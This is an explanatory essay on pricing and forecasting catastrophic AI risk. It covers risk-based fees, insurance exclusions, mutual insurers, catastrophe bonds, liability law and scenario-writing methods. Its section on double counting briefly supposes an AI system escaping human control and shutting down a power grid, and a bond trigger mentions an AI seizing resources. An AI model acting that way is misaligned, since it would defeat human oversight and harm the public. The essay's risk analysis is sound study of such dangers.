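Suppose the agency in Trout's program puts the cost of a disaster at $1 trillion. If forecasters lower their estimate of its probability for a training run from 0.3% to 0.2%, the developer's fee falls from $3 billion to $2 billion.

A developer would pay well for a study that lowered the estimate, but an accurate study might raise it. Accuracy is worth money to the developer only if it changes a decision.

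Suppose experts think the true chance is equally likely to be 0.2% or 0.4%, so the fee is based on the average, 0.3%. The developer expects to earn $3.5 billion from the model before paying the fee. Without further research, it goes ahead, pays $3 billion and keeps $0.5 billion. Now suppose a study could first show which figure is right. If it is 0.2%, the developer pays $2 billion and keeps $1.5 billion. If it is 0.4%, the fee would be $4 billion, so the developer cancels the run and keeps nothing. The average result with the study is $0.75 billion, so the study is worth up to $250 million. If the developer expected to earn $10 billion, it would go ahead in either case, and the study would be worth nothing for this decision.

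Research on safeguards would probably sell better. Suppose the developer has time to install only one of two safeguards before a release. One lowers the risk from 0.3% to 0.2% and the other does nothing, but the developer doesn't know which is which. Choosing at random saves $500 million in fees on average, while choosing correctly saves $1 billion, so research that identifies the effective safeguard is worth $500 million to the developer. The developer gets the lower fee only if the forecasters who set it also learn which safeguard is effective.

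### Who would pay

Developers have the best evidence and the strongest motive to slant it. A company could commission ten studies and publish the lowest estimate. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage bonds, and the agencies gave top ratings to many bonds that later failed. Trout's survey avoids part of this problem because the government pays the forecasters.

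Insurers lose money whether they overestimate or underestimate a risk. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) estimates, based on conversations with insurers, that they would charge 6% to 10% of the policy limit for a few hundred million dollars of catastrophic AI cover. Typical cyber policies cost 0.05% to 0.5%. At 8%, a $300 million policy would cost $24 million a year. If the annual chance of a full payout were 1%, claims would average only $3 million a year, and a rival with convincing evidence of the lower risk could charge half as much and still expect a profit. If the chance were 10%, the insurer would lose an average of $6 million a year.

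Governments bear whatever loss is left over, so they should want accurate estimates too, but they don't always act on them. For decades the US flood insurance program charged many homeowners less than their risk justified. In 2012 Congress ordered the program to move toward risk-based rates, but in 2014, after homeowners protested, Congress repealed or slowed many of the increases. In 2017 Congress cancelled $16 billion of the program's debt. Frontier AI developers are fewer and richer than homeowners, and could press for the same treatment.

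These buyers can pay for forecasts in several ways:

| Form of payment | Who pays | What the buyer gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey rewards | Government | Experts' probabilities for any scenario it can describe | Nobody may ever learn who was right |
| Commissioned models | Insurers, regulators | A simulation they can run again as conditions change | Outsiders can rarely check the assumptions |
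| Tradeable contracts | Traders and investors, sometimes with a sponsor's subsidy | A price that moves with the news | Someone must be able to verify the outcome |

A fee like Trout's would pay for surveys directly. It would also encourage the other two, since a developer or insurer with money at stake wants to know what the next survey will find.

### Why too few people produce forecasts

Forecasts are a public good in the same way as safety research, because they can cost a great deal to produce but almost nothing to copy. Suppose a model of AI failures costs $5 million to build and would save each of ten insurers $2 million. Together the insurers would save $20 million, but none would build the model alone.

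Trout and colleagues make this argument about accumulation risk, the danger that one event will cause claims on many policies at once. They expect no more than 50 people worldwide work full-time on failures that arise when many AI agents interact. They want modelling firms and regulators to develop AI disaster scenarios with figures such as the 1-in-100-year loss, the loss with a 1% chance of being exceeded in any year.

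A modelling firm can solve the payment problem by keeping its model secret and selling access. Insurers in new lines of business have often kept claims data to themselves for the same reason. But secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to find mistakes. Trout's fee offers another solution, because the government buys the estimates and could publish them.

### Hurricane Andrew

The history of catastrophe modelling is a good test of whether people with money at stake will pay for forecasts. In 1987 Karen Clark founded Applied Insurance Research (AIR) in Boston, and Risk Management Solutions (RMS) grew out of work at Stanford University a year later. At the time, insurers set hurricane premiums mainly from their own claims over the previous few decades. Few severe storms had hit Florida in that period and many people had moved to its coast, so past claims were a poor guide to losses from the next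 storm.

Clark's model used historical records to simulate thousands of possible hurricanes, each with its own path and strength. For each storm, it estimated the damage to buildings in a database of insured property and added up the claims. It then estimated how often losses of a given size would occur, including losses larger than any on record. Some insurers bought the model, but few relied on it. The most expensive hurricane they had seen was Hugo in 1989, at about $4 billion.

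Hurricane Andrew struck south of Miami on August 24, 1992. AIR soon told its clients that insured losses could exceed $13 billion, which many in the industry found hard to believe. The final figure was about $15.5 billion, and about ten insurers failed.

Models became standard within a few years. Investors put about $4 billion into new reinsurers in Bermuda, which used models to choose and price their risks. A third modelling firm, EQECAT, entered the market in 1994. Rating agencies began to ask insurers for modelled losses, and in 1995 Florida set up a commission to review the models that insurers used to justify their rates. The state later paid for a public model so that regulators could compare it with the private ones. In 2021 Moody's bought RMS for about $2 billion.

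Before 1992, insurers had billions of dollars at stake and could already buy the forecasts. Most took them seriously only after a disaster had bankrupted competitors, and after rating agencies and regulators had begun to ask for them. This favors a mandatory fee, because having money at risk was not enough to persuade most insurers, and a fee would make developers pay according to the forecasts whether or not they believed them.

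Hurricanes are also much easier to model than AI disasters. Records of US landfalls go back more than a century, and every season brings new storms to check the models against. Terrorism is a closer comparison. All three modelling firms released terrorism models in 2002, the year after the September 11 attacks. The firms could calculate what a bomb would do to a building, but had to rely heavily on expert judgement to estimate how often attacks would happen.

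Expert judgement can mislead even hurricane modellers. In 2005 RMS asked four hurricane scientists how active the next five years would be. It then raised its estimates of expected losses by about 40% across Florida, the Gulf Coast and the Southeast, and insurers used the new figures to seek higher premiums. No hurricane made landfall in Florida between 2006 and 2015. That may have been luck, but the episode shows that a lot of money can depend on a few people's estimates.

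### AI insurance in late 2026

More than 90% of insured AI risk is still in policies that neither mention nor exclude AI, according to the broker Aon, cited in *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. Insurers call this silent coverage. They did not charge for AI when they wrote these policies, so they had no need for a forecast of what it might cost them.

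Insurers are now preparing to exclude AI risk. Insurance Services Office, the statistics company that collects answers to the Treasury's data call, also writes standard policy forms that many US insurers use. In January 2026 it introduced three optional exclusions for general liability policies, which cover a business when it injures people, damages their property or defames them. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes all three. The broadest excludes all of these harms if they arise from generative AI. Another excludes only harms such as defamation, and the third applies to injuries and damage from a company's products or finished work.

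Some insurers have gone further. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* reports that W.R. Berkley has an "absolute" exclusion for any actual or alleged use of AI by anyone. A defendant could lose its cover merely because a plaintiff alleged that AI was involved.

Hunton's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies in 49 states by mid-2026. But CSIS counts only more than 60 insurers that filed in 2026, and reports that state regulators had approved over 80% of requests by April. If the review counted each state separately, a single insurer that filed all three standard forms in all 49 states would account for 147 of the exclusions.

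An insurer may also file an exclusion without using it. AIG adopts the standard forms automatically and has said it has no current plans to apply the AI exclusion. Verisk owns Insurance Services Office, and in July a Verisk executive who helped write the forms told Jergler he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Hunton describes the rollout as limited.

Marsh, the largest insurance broker, is trying to stop insurers from excluding AI from their policies. In October 2026 the head of its brokerage business wrote to insurers that doing so would be a "backward step", and that Marsh would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer did. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty". Marsh represents the buyers of insurance, so it has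 a commercial interest in broad policies.

### How much cover is for sale

Insurers that do offer AI cover offer little of it. The reinsurer Munich Re sells cover of up to $50 million for errors by AI models, and CSIS finds that specialist policies generally stop at $25 million to $50 million. OpenAI has reportedly arranged up to $300 million in cover. In *The coverage gap*, Kevin Kalinich of Aon estimates that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but he worries about a fault in a widely used model that causes thousands of claims at once.

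Anthropic gave investors a similar warning in October 2026, in the registration statement for its stock market listing. It wrote that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity or expertise of any single insurer, and potentially of "the insurance industry in the aggregate". National Law Review quotes the passage, along with a warning that the company may be unable to buy some AI cover at a reasonable price, or at all. Companies have a legal reason to list every serious risk before they sell shares, so the filing is weak evidence that Anthropic expects a catastrophe. It is better evidence about the insurance market, where Anthropic is a customer.

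Anthropic can already pay far more than its insurers would. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a newsletter commentary, puts the company's money on hand at $131 billion, more than 2,600 times Munich Re's $50 million limit. A policy of that size therefore does almost nothing to solve the judgment-proof problem, in which a company can't pay for all the harm it causes. The policy's main value is that an outsider has examined the system and risked some money on the result.

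Specialist start-ups sell this kind of examination, including Testudo, Armilla and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), whose co-founder Rune Kvist used to work at Anthropic. Insurers often price AI policies by running simulations to measure a system's error rate. If a chatbot invents a refund policy in one conversation out of a thousand, 10,000 test conversations should reveal about ten cases. The insurer multiplies that rate by the number of real conversations and the usual cost of a claim to estimate its losses.

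This is a market for AI forecasts, in which companies compete to make them and stand to lose money if they are wrong. But the method needs failures that are common enough to show up in testing, so it can't measure a 0.01% annual chance of a catastrophe that depends on attackers, governments and millions of other AI systems. Some policies don't try to cover unfamiliar behavior. Hunton notes that certain AI policies exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain, which could include most advanced models.

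### What the exclusions say about the risk

The exclusions are weak evidence of coming losses, because past exclusions have been a poor guide. In the 1990s insurers took extensive steps to exclude losses from the Y2K computer bug, which then did little damage, partly because companies had fixed their systems. Before September 2001 insurers covered terrorism in ordinary policies without charging for it, and they were unprepared for the attacks.

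An insurer may exclude a risk because it expects large losses, can't estimate them, fears that many claims might arrive together, or can't tell how courts will read the policy. The last three reasons can all apply to a modest risk. Many AI exclusions are also only options that insurers want to have ready. The standard forms deal with generative AI in general liability policies, where most claims would be for ordinary harms such as defamation or a faulty product, so they are very weak evidence of how likely a trillion-dollar disaster is.

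The exclusions show that insurers lack estimates they trust. The exclusions also reduce demand for better estimates, because an insurer that has excluded AI from its coverage no longer loses money when a forecast is wrong.

### Will insurers price AI safety well?

*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) predicts that insurers will do a poor job of assessing AI risks, judging by their record with cyberattacks. Companies rarely had to report attacks, so insurers had little data, and attackers kept changing their methods. A surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

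Insurers also had trouble telling careful customers from careless ones. They relied on long questionnaires, partly because customers could switch to a less intrusive competitor. They based most premiums on revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security saved little on its insurance. After an attack, lawyers provided by insurers sometimes discouraged investigators from recording which safeguards had been in place, because a plaintiff might use that information in court. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to behave similarly, helping customers limit their liability without making their systems much safer.

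Trout replies that even a crude price is useful. If premiums rise with the scale of a developer's business, rapid expansion costs more, even when the insurer can't judge how careful the developer is. Insurers can also pay experts to attack an AI system and see how it fails, rather than wait for accidents. Cyber insurers have improved too. They now scan customers' systems continuously and have agreed on some basic requirements, such as a second proof of identity at login.

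Trout thinks insurers could do better still with catastrophes, provided they have a lot to lose. When claims are small, an insurer can start with a low price and adjust it as losses come in. But it can't do that with an event that might bankrupt it the first time, so it has to study the causes in advance, as nuclear insurers did with some success.

Trout is right about crude prices, but the evidence on catastrophes is weaker. Trout notes that cyber insurance is profitable, which suggests that insurers price the total risk reasonably well. However, Trout's longer paper says that the vast majority of cyber insurance has low limits or excludes some kinds of catastrophe, so these profits are not evidence of how well insurers price the losses left out. It also finds that insurers have done badly with dangers they had not thought about, including terrorism before 2001 and business losses from pandemic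 lockdowns. Trout now works for AIUC, which has a stake in this argument, but finished the research before joining.

The two sides agree that insurers need better data and that governments should make companies report more. Schwarcz and Wolff think cyber insurance would be much stronger today if the United States had required reports of attacks 20 years earlier. Such reporting may matter more to forecasters than the dispute over pricing, because incident reports would help them whoever pays for their work.

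### A mutual insurer

For private insurance, Trout prefers a nonprofit mutual owned by the AI developers. It would charge each member according to its risk and scale, and pay for accidents out of a common fund. US nuclear operators have such a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited.

A mutual would ease the public-good problem. When one insurer among many pays for research, its competitors share the benefit. A mutual that covers the whole industry would keep the savings for its members, so in the earlier example it would pay $5 million for the model and gain the full $20 million. It could also borrow its members' engineers, who know the technology better than any outside insurer. And each member would have a reason to report the others' dangerous behavior, because it would help pay for their accidents.

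To start such a market, Trout proposes that the government require a few leading developers to carry at least about $2 billion of insurance for named catastrophic risks. The policies could not exclude biological weapons or failures of critical infrastructure. Developers could not use captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent, because a captive would not check its parent independently. If the developers failed to form a mutual insurer, the government could make ordinary insurers offer the cover jointly, probably at a higher price. A $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year if the premium were 10% of the limit.

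The main weakness of a mutual for frontier AI is that it might have only five members, whereas the owners of 95 US reactors share the cost of a nuclear accident. A $2 billion loss would cost each member $400 million, and a flaw common to all their models could cause losses for every member in the same week. Members would also want the official estimate of the danger to be low, since a high one might bring regulation. A mutual would probably be good at comparing its members, but I would trust it less to judge how dangerous the industry is as a whole.

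### Catastrophe bonds

In the years after Andrew, insurers also began to sell some of their hurricane risk to investors through catastrophe bonds. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds for AI. A developer would set up a separate company to sell the bond to investors and hold their money in safe assets as collateral. Each year the developer would pay investors a coupon, which works like an insurance premium. If a defined disaster happened, the company would use some or all of the collateral to pay for the damage, and the investors would lose that money.

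The trigger, which defines the disaster, could be a court award, total AI losses across the industry, or a measurable event such as an AI system gaining control of resources above some threshold. A court award is accurate but may take years. A measurable event allows quick payment, but someone has to choose in advance an event that reliably indicates a catastrophe. The proposal's suggested combination uses a measurable event to freeze the money and a court to decide later whether to release it.

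AI Frontiers assumes that investors would lose 2% of their money a year on average, and would want four to six times that amount on top for taking an unfamiliar risk:

Coupon = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million total would support roughly $350 million to $500 million of collateral. The coupon would vary with an independent safety rating, so safer developers would pay less.

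The 2% is a guess, but once investors traded the bonds, the price would give some information about the risk. If the coupon settled at 12% and investors wanted a premium of five times the expected loss, on top of the loss itself, they would be expecting to lose 2% a year. If they wanted a premium of only twice the expected loss, that loss would be 4%. The proposal gives two to five as the historical range for catastrophe bonds, so the price alone would leave the estimate uncertain by a factor of two. An AI disaster would probably also bring down technology stocks, and investors who already own those stocks would want a higher coupon on a bond that fails at the same time. The higher coupon would make the risk look greater than investors believe it is.

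The price would also not reflect how far the damage exceeds the size of the bond, because investors would lose the same $500 million of collateral whether the damage was $1 billion or $1 trillion.

AI Frontiers argues that even a failure to sell the bonds would suggest that the risk is higher than developers or regulators assume. But it could equally mean that investors did not understand the trigger, or suspected that developers knew more than they did. Trout and colleagues also raise the problem of developers knowing more than investors, and conclude that someone would still have to do the expensive work of assessing the risk before a bond could sell. Catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market.

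### Liability and the government backstop

A developer that can't be sued for a disaster has little reason to insure against it or to pay for a forecast of it. Weil and Arnold (2025) made this point to a California policy group whose draft report had suggested that insurance could work without liability.

California has nonetheless moved away from liability. In 2024 its governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have made some developers liable for harm their models caused. The law he signed in 2025, SB 53, focuses on transparency. Schwarcz and Wolff note that it limits penalties to $1 million for incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The European Commission has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, and the European Parliament declined to challenge the withdrawal, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*.

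Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for harm from defective ones. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would instead protect developers from some lawsuits over professionals' use of their systems if they published enough technical information. The AI LEAD Act would increase demand for forecasts of ordinary AI harms and the RISE Act would reduce it, but neither would solve the judgment-proof problem for the largest disasters.

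Hindustan Times reports that some people in the industry want the US government to cover losses that insurers can't. The effect on forecasting would depend on the terms. The federal terrorism insurance program charges insurers nothing in advance for protection, so they have less reason to study the losses that the government would pay. If the government charged a premium based on risk, it would need a probability for each scenario, and so would everyone who had to pay.

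### Money released by a forecast

Forecasts can also direct money without insurance. *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience*, an essay from the forecasting group Sentinel, suggests that funders promise money and release it when a trusted forecast passes 5%, 50% or 75%. Its example is $100 million to respond to an AI-enabled cyberattack that causes more than $1 billion of damage. A funder who thinks such an attack will never happen could still make the promise, since it would expect to pay nothing.

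Aid agencies already release money based on flood forecasts. In July 2020 the United Nations released $5.2 million for Bangladesh before the water peaked, because a flood forecast had crossed an agreed level. People received help while they could still protect their food and animals.

The right amount to release depends on the threshold. At a 5% chance, a $1 billion attack has an expected cost of $50 million, so spending the full $100 million would not make sense even if it were certain to prevent the attack. At 10%, the expected cost equals the $100 million. A funder could therefore release a small part at 5% and more as the forecast rises. The funder would have to accept that, if the 5% forecasts are accurate, no attack will follow 19 out of 20 early payments.

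Using a forecast in this way also gives people a reason to distort it. The same essay describes a hypothetical set of 100 AI questions on the prediction market Polymarket, with $1 million each to support trading. If the price on one of those questions determined whether a $100 million fund was released, an organization hoping to receive the money could afford to lose $1 million pushing the price past the threshold. The recipients in Bangladesh had no way to push up their forecast, which came from a model of river levels.

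## Who should write the scenarios, and when is another one worth paying for?

Forecasters can only put a probability on a disaster that someone has described. In Trout's program, a scenario missing from the agency's list adds nothing to the fee, however dangerous it is. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter and colleagues propose a way to keep adding to such a list. One group would write scenarios, another would estimate how likely and how costly they are, and they would repeat this for as long as it was worth the money. Scenarios are cheap compared with the losses they describe, so an agency should probably commission far more than the one a year that the Treasury writes for terrorism. The harder problem is that a detailed story tends to seem more likely than it is.

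### Disasters nobody has imagined

A regulator reviewing a new drug already knows most of what could go wrong. Many drugs damage the liver, for example, and doctors know how to detect the damage and what it does to patients. The regulator still has to find out how often this drug will cause it. The economist Frank Knight used the word "uncertainty" for the harder situation where people can list the possible events but can't give them probabilities. Carpenter and colleagues argue that with advanced AI, even the list of possible events is incomplete.

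Past disasters are a poor guide to which scenarios are missing. Nassim Taleb, who writes about rare events, uses the term "Lucretius problem" for the mistaken belief that nothing worse can happen than the worst thing that already has. A city makes this mistake if it builds a sea wall just high enough for the worst flood on record.

Carpenter and colleagues sort catastrophes into three classes. Observed events have happened, like the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024. Imagined events have not happened, but someone has described them in enough detail to price, as the Treasury did with the attack on Ashburn's data centers. Unimagined events are the rest, which they label *solus Deus scit*, Latin for "God alone knows".

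Writing a scenario turns an unimagined event into an imagined one. In the model, nobody forgets a scenario, so an imagined event stays imagined. Given enough time, every possible disaster would happen and become known that way. People write scenarios to learn about these disasters sooner and at less cost.

### The cycle of writing and underwriting

Each round has five steps:

1. An agency writes a disaster scenario. The agency could be a government department, an insurer or a nonprofit.
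2. Underwriters estimate how likely the scenario is over a given period, and the loss if it happens.
3. Meanwhile, they update their estimates for disasters that have really occurred.
4. The agency pools the estimates into a single figure for all the risks that people have observed or imagined.
5. It publishes the scenario and the new figures, then starts on another scenario.

The terrorism data call covers only part of this cycle, since the Treasury asks insurers for losses and not for probabilities.

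A scenario in this scheme is a chain of events, each caused by people, machines or nature. It should include at least one point where a different action would have prevented the disaster. Underwriters can then price the scenario with and without that action. Suppose a week-long cloud outage would cost $20 billion and has a 2% chance of happening each year, so the expected loss is $400 million a year. A rule requiring backups with a second provider would be worth up to $200 million a year if it halved the damage.

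*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at the research organization RAND, recommends asking conditional questions of this kind. They write that officials have made little use of forecasts partly because knowing an event has a 20% chance of happening doesn't show whether a particular policy would change that chance.

### What an analyst misses without scenarios

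The calculations in *Dark Speculation* start from a standard insurance model called the compound Poisson process. Disasters of a given type arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per year, and each causes a loss that varies around an average of ξ. In the simplest version, the time since the last disaster has no effect on the chance of another. The expected loss is then:

Expected yearly loss = λ × ξ

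If λ is 0.02, the disaster happens once every 50 years on average. The chance of at least one is about 2% in a single year and 18% over ten years. With an average loss of $50 billion, the expected loss is $1 billion a year.

Now take an analyst who has never seen the scenario. The analyst might think of the danger anyway, and π is the probability of that. The paper's first lemma, or intermediate result, gives the analyst's average error compared with the underwriters' estimate:

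Error = (π − 1) × λ × ξ

If π is 30%, the analyst understates the yearly loss by $0.7 billion on average (0.7 × $1 billion). The errors for different types of disaster add up, so ten similar types would make the error $7 billion. The analyst also understates how much losses vary from year to year, which matters to an insurer deciding how much to hold in reserve.

The lemma compares the analyst with the underwriters, not with the truth. Carpenter and colleagues assume in a footnote that the unaided analyst can't estimate an imagined risk better than someone who uses scenarios. Much of the benefit in the model comes from this assumption.

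Suppose the disaster's true rate is 0.002, a tenth of the underwriters' estimate, so the true expected loss is $0.1 billion a year. The underwriters put the loss at $1 billion, and the analyst's average estimate is $0.3 billion, which is closer. In this example, the analyst does better whenever the true expected loss is below $0.65 billion, the midpoint between the two estimates.

A later version of the model includes underwriters' mistakes but assumes that they average out to zero, so they make the pooled figure noisier without pushing it up or down. Real underwriters, however, can all be wrong in the same direction, particularly about events none of them has seen. Leaving out a real danger still makes the total too low, as in the lemma, but how much too low depends on how good the underwriters are, which only experience can show. Carpenter and colleagues accept this and write that the best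 test of their idea is to try it.

### When to stop

The stopping rule compares the cost of one more round with its benefits. An agency should commission another scenario if:

Cost of writing + cost of underwriting ≤ gain in accuracy + gain in prevention + option value

Option value is the benefit of being able to act in the future on what people learn now. The paper proves that a best stopping point exists, although people may never reach it if new kinds of disaster keep appearing.

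For example, suppose a round costs $2 million, and every $100 of error in the expected loss wastes $1 on badly set fees and misdirected precautions. Correcting the $0.7 billion error then saves $7 million, so the scenario is worth paying for. A variation on the same story might correct only another $100 million of error, which saves $1 million. The agency should not pay for the variation unless it is also likely to reveal a precaution worth at least $1 million.

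Early scenarios are usually the most valuable, partly because analysts slowly learn about the dangers from other sources even if they never commission any. They also learn less from a second story about a cloud outage than from the first. But new technology can make further scenarios valuable again. In April 2026, the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in leading banks to discuss the threats from Anthropic's Claude Mythos model (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026, *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*). An agency that had stopped writing scenarios about bank failures would have had good reason to start again.

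The rule is hard to apply because the agency has to guess the value of a scenario before anyone has written it. Ecologists face a similar problem when they decide whether to keep searching a forest for new species. A method developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimates the chance that the next find will be a new species as the share of finds so far that belong to species seen only once. If independent teams wrote 100 scenarios and 30 each described a kind of disaster found in no other scenario, the next scenario would have about a 30% chance of describing a new kind. If only three did, the chance would be about 3%, and the agency could consider stopping.

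This method predicts only what writers will think of. Teams with the same training could run out of ideas and still miss a large danger, so an agency would learn more from ten teams with different training than from one team working ten times as long.

Money is unlikely to be the main limit at first, since the terrorism data call is cheap. Pace is more of a problem, because covering 30 kinds of AI disaster at one scenario a year would take 30 years. Carpenter and colleagues recommend working on several types of risk in parallel, which an agency could do by giving different scenarios to different groups of underwriters.

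### Keeping writers and underwriters apart

Carpenter and colleagues keep scenario writers separate from underwriters, as the Treasury does in its data call, because a writer who has spent months making a disaster believable may come to believe it. Underwriters who had no part in the writing can more easily call it far-fetched.

The arrangement fails if the underwriters are frightened too. In the paper, a "red line event" is a risk whose expected loss is so large that a regulator would ban or delay the technology. Suppose the limit is $5 billion a year and the agency averages successive estimates of the same type of risk. Three groups of underwriters each put the expected loss at $1 billion. A fourth group panics and says $21 billion, which raises the average to $6 billion and triggers a ban. With 19 earlier estimates of $1 billion instead of three, the average would have risen only to $2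 billion. False alarms are therefore more likely early on, when each estimate has more weight. An analyst who had never read the frightening scenario might have avoided the mistake.

Carpenter and colleagues argue in the 2026 essay that underwriting would calm exaggerated fears about AI, because underwriters give little weight to the least plausible catastrophes. The data call can't support this claim, since it has never included a question about how plausible a scenario is. The mathematical version of the argument doesn't support it either, because it assumes that underwriters lower their estimate of a disaster's likelihood when the story is more exaggerated, and then shows that this improves the result.

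Underwriters also have experience making estimates with their own money at stake, which the essay counts in their favor. In a hypothetical exercise, however, an insurer doesn't sell cover at a price based on the probability it reports, so it loses nothing if that probability is wrong. Skeptical underwriters might also dismiss a real danger. Before September 2001, an underwriter who gave a low probability to a terrorism scenario could have cited the whole industry's practice in support.

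Keeping the writers and underwriters separate is still worthwhile because it costs little and makes disagreement visible. If the writers give a scenario a 5% chance and the underwriters give it 0.01%, the agency at least knows which scenario to investigate.

### Why a detailed story seems more likely

Adding a detail to a story can only lower its probability or leave it unchanged. The chance of a flood caused by an earthquake can't be higher than the chance of a flood from any cause. The conjunction fallacy is the tendency to judge the more detailed story more likely.

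In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman named Linda to 142 students. She was outspoken, had studied philosophy and had joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. The students had to choose whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of the students, 85% chose the second option, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

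Tversky and Kahneman checked whether the students had taken "bank teller" to mean one who was not a feminist. They asked another group to rate how likely each statement was on a nine-point scale, and 82% still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. When people chose which statement to bet on for a possible $10, 56% made the mistake.

The forecasting experiments are closer to an agency's problem. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, and 245 students about the following year. Some respondents saw only an outcome, and others saw the same outcome with a possible cause.

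| Outcome | Added cause | Respondents | Outcome alone | With the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | Soviet invasion of Poland | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Flood drowns more than 1,000 people in North America | Earthquake in California | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |

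The figures are geometric means, a type of average that reduces the influence of very high answers. For a disaster costing $1 trillion, the gap in the first row would be between fees of $1.4 billion and $4.7 billion.

These results can also be read in favor of scenario writing. Different people answered each version, and the forecasters who read about Poland may have learned of a route to a diplomatic break that the others had overlooked. If so, 0.14% was too low and the scenario helped correct it. The two averages contradict each other, so at least one must be wrong, but we can't tell which from the experiment. An agency would face the same doubt whenever a new scenario raised an estimate.

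Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and for showing that an outcome was possible. They warned that using scenarios as the main tool for estimating probabilities could be "highly misleading".

Asking for counts instead of percentages can help. In a question about a health survey, 65% of students gave a higher percentage for men who had had a heart attack and were over 55 than for men who had had a heart attack. When the question asked for the number of men out of 100, 25% made this mistake. The rate fell to 11% when students also had to estimate how many of the men were over 55. An agency could likewise ask underwriters to imagine 10,000 possible versions of next year, then estimate in how many a major cloud provider fails for a week and in how many of those a cyberattack is the cause. Nobody knows whether this works as well for disasters that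 might appear in only one version out of 10,000.

Planners can avoid the problem by not using probabilities. Sarma and colleagues point out that defense planners prepare for contingencies that are plausible and serious without first agreeing on how likely they are, and suggest treating forecasts about advanced AI the same way. This would suit a government that wanted to require backups or security measures, but it would not be enough to set a fee, which requires a numerical estimate.

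### Specific and vague questions

Carpenter and colleagues object that most prediction markets use vague questions, such as whether a terrorist attack will occur in Paris before some date. Such an attack could injure one person or destroy a district, so nobody could usefully estimate its cost. The Treasury's Atlanta scenario instead places a radioactive car bomb at a named street corner at 11 a.m. on a particular Tuesday. This let insurers work out which of their customers were nearby, and the total came to $10.1 billion.

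The same detail makes the scenario almost useless for estimating a probability. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year of such a bomb somewhere in the United States, spread evenly over 50 cities and 365 days. The chance of one in Atlanta on that particular day is about one in 18 million, and the expected loss is about $550. If Atlanta is typical, the expected loss from all such attacks is $10.1 million a year.

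An agency should therefore use the detailed scenario to estimate the loss, but ask for the probability of a broader, clearly defined event, such as any radioactive bomb in a US city that causes more than $1 billion of insured losses next year. It would also need the average loss from such events. A bomb in a business district during working hours probably does more damage than most, so multiplying its cost by the probability of the broader event would make the fee too high. Pricing several examples of the broader event would give a better average.

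### Gaps and double counting

Good estimates for each scenario can still produce a bad total. In the model, the agency averages its estimates within each type of risk and then adds the types together. This works if each scenario within a type gives another estimate of the same risk. But suppose ten scenarios describe ten different causes of a week-long cloud outage, each with a 0.1% chance of happening this year. The chance that at least one of them causes an outage is about 1%, but averaging gives 0.1%.

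Adding up the losses from every category can cause the opposite error, because a scenario that fits two categories may be counted twice. Trout and colleagues divide catastrophic AI risk into weapons of mass destruction, the collapse of critical infrastructure, and loss of control. An AI system that escaped human control and shut down a power grid would belong in the last two. If that scenario had a 1% chance and would cost $100 billion, counting it twice would add $1 billion to the expected loss. *Dark Speculation* uses four example categories, which are transport and other infrastructure, energy, biological risks and military escalation, and it has no separate category for loss of control.

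The usual solution is a tree. An agency would sort disasters first by what happens and then by cause, so that each event fits on only one branch. The last branch at each level would be "anything else".

People are bad at judging that last branch. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people diagrams of the reasons a car might fail to start and asked how often each was to blame. With a full diagram, people attributed about 8% of failures to "all other problems". When the researchers removed several major branches, that share should have risen to about 47%, but it rose to only 14%. Even a long list of AI disasters could therefore leave readers too confident that little is missing, a danger Carpenter and colleagues also mention.

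In *Fault Trees*, splitting a problem into two branches also made it seem more important. A developer could take advantage of this by asking the agency to merge the scenarios that apply to its own models and split those that apply to its competitors'.

Imagining scenarios can inflate experts' probability estimates too. Econlib (2006) describes an exercise in which the political psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts to imagine many possible futures for Canada, including ways it might break apart. Before the exercise, their probabilities for the outcomes added up to about 100%. Afterwards, the average total was 158%.

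Statistical correction can remove some of this inflation. *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* found that intelligence analysts also gave higher probabilities to possibilities that the researchers had broken into parts. Adjusting each analyst's answers so that they added up properly, and then combining the answers across analysts, cut the average error by 61%.

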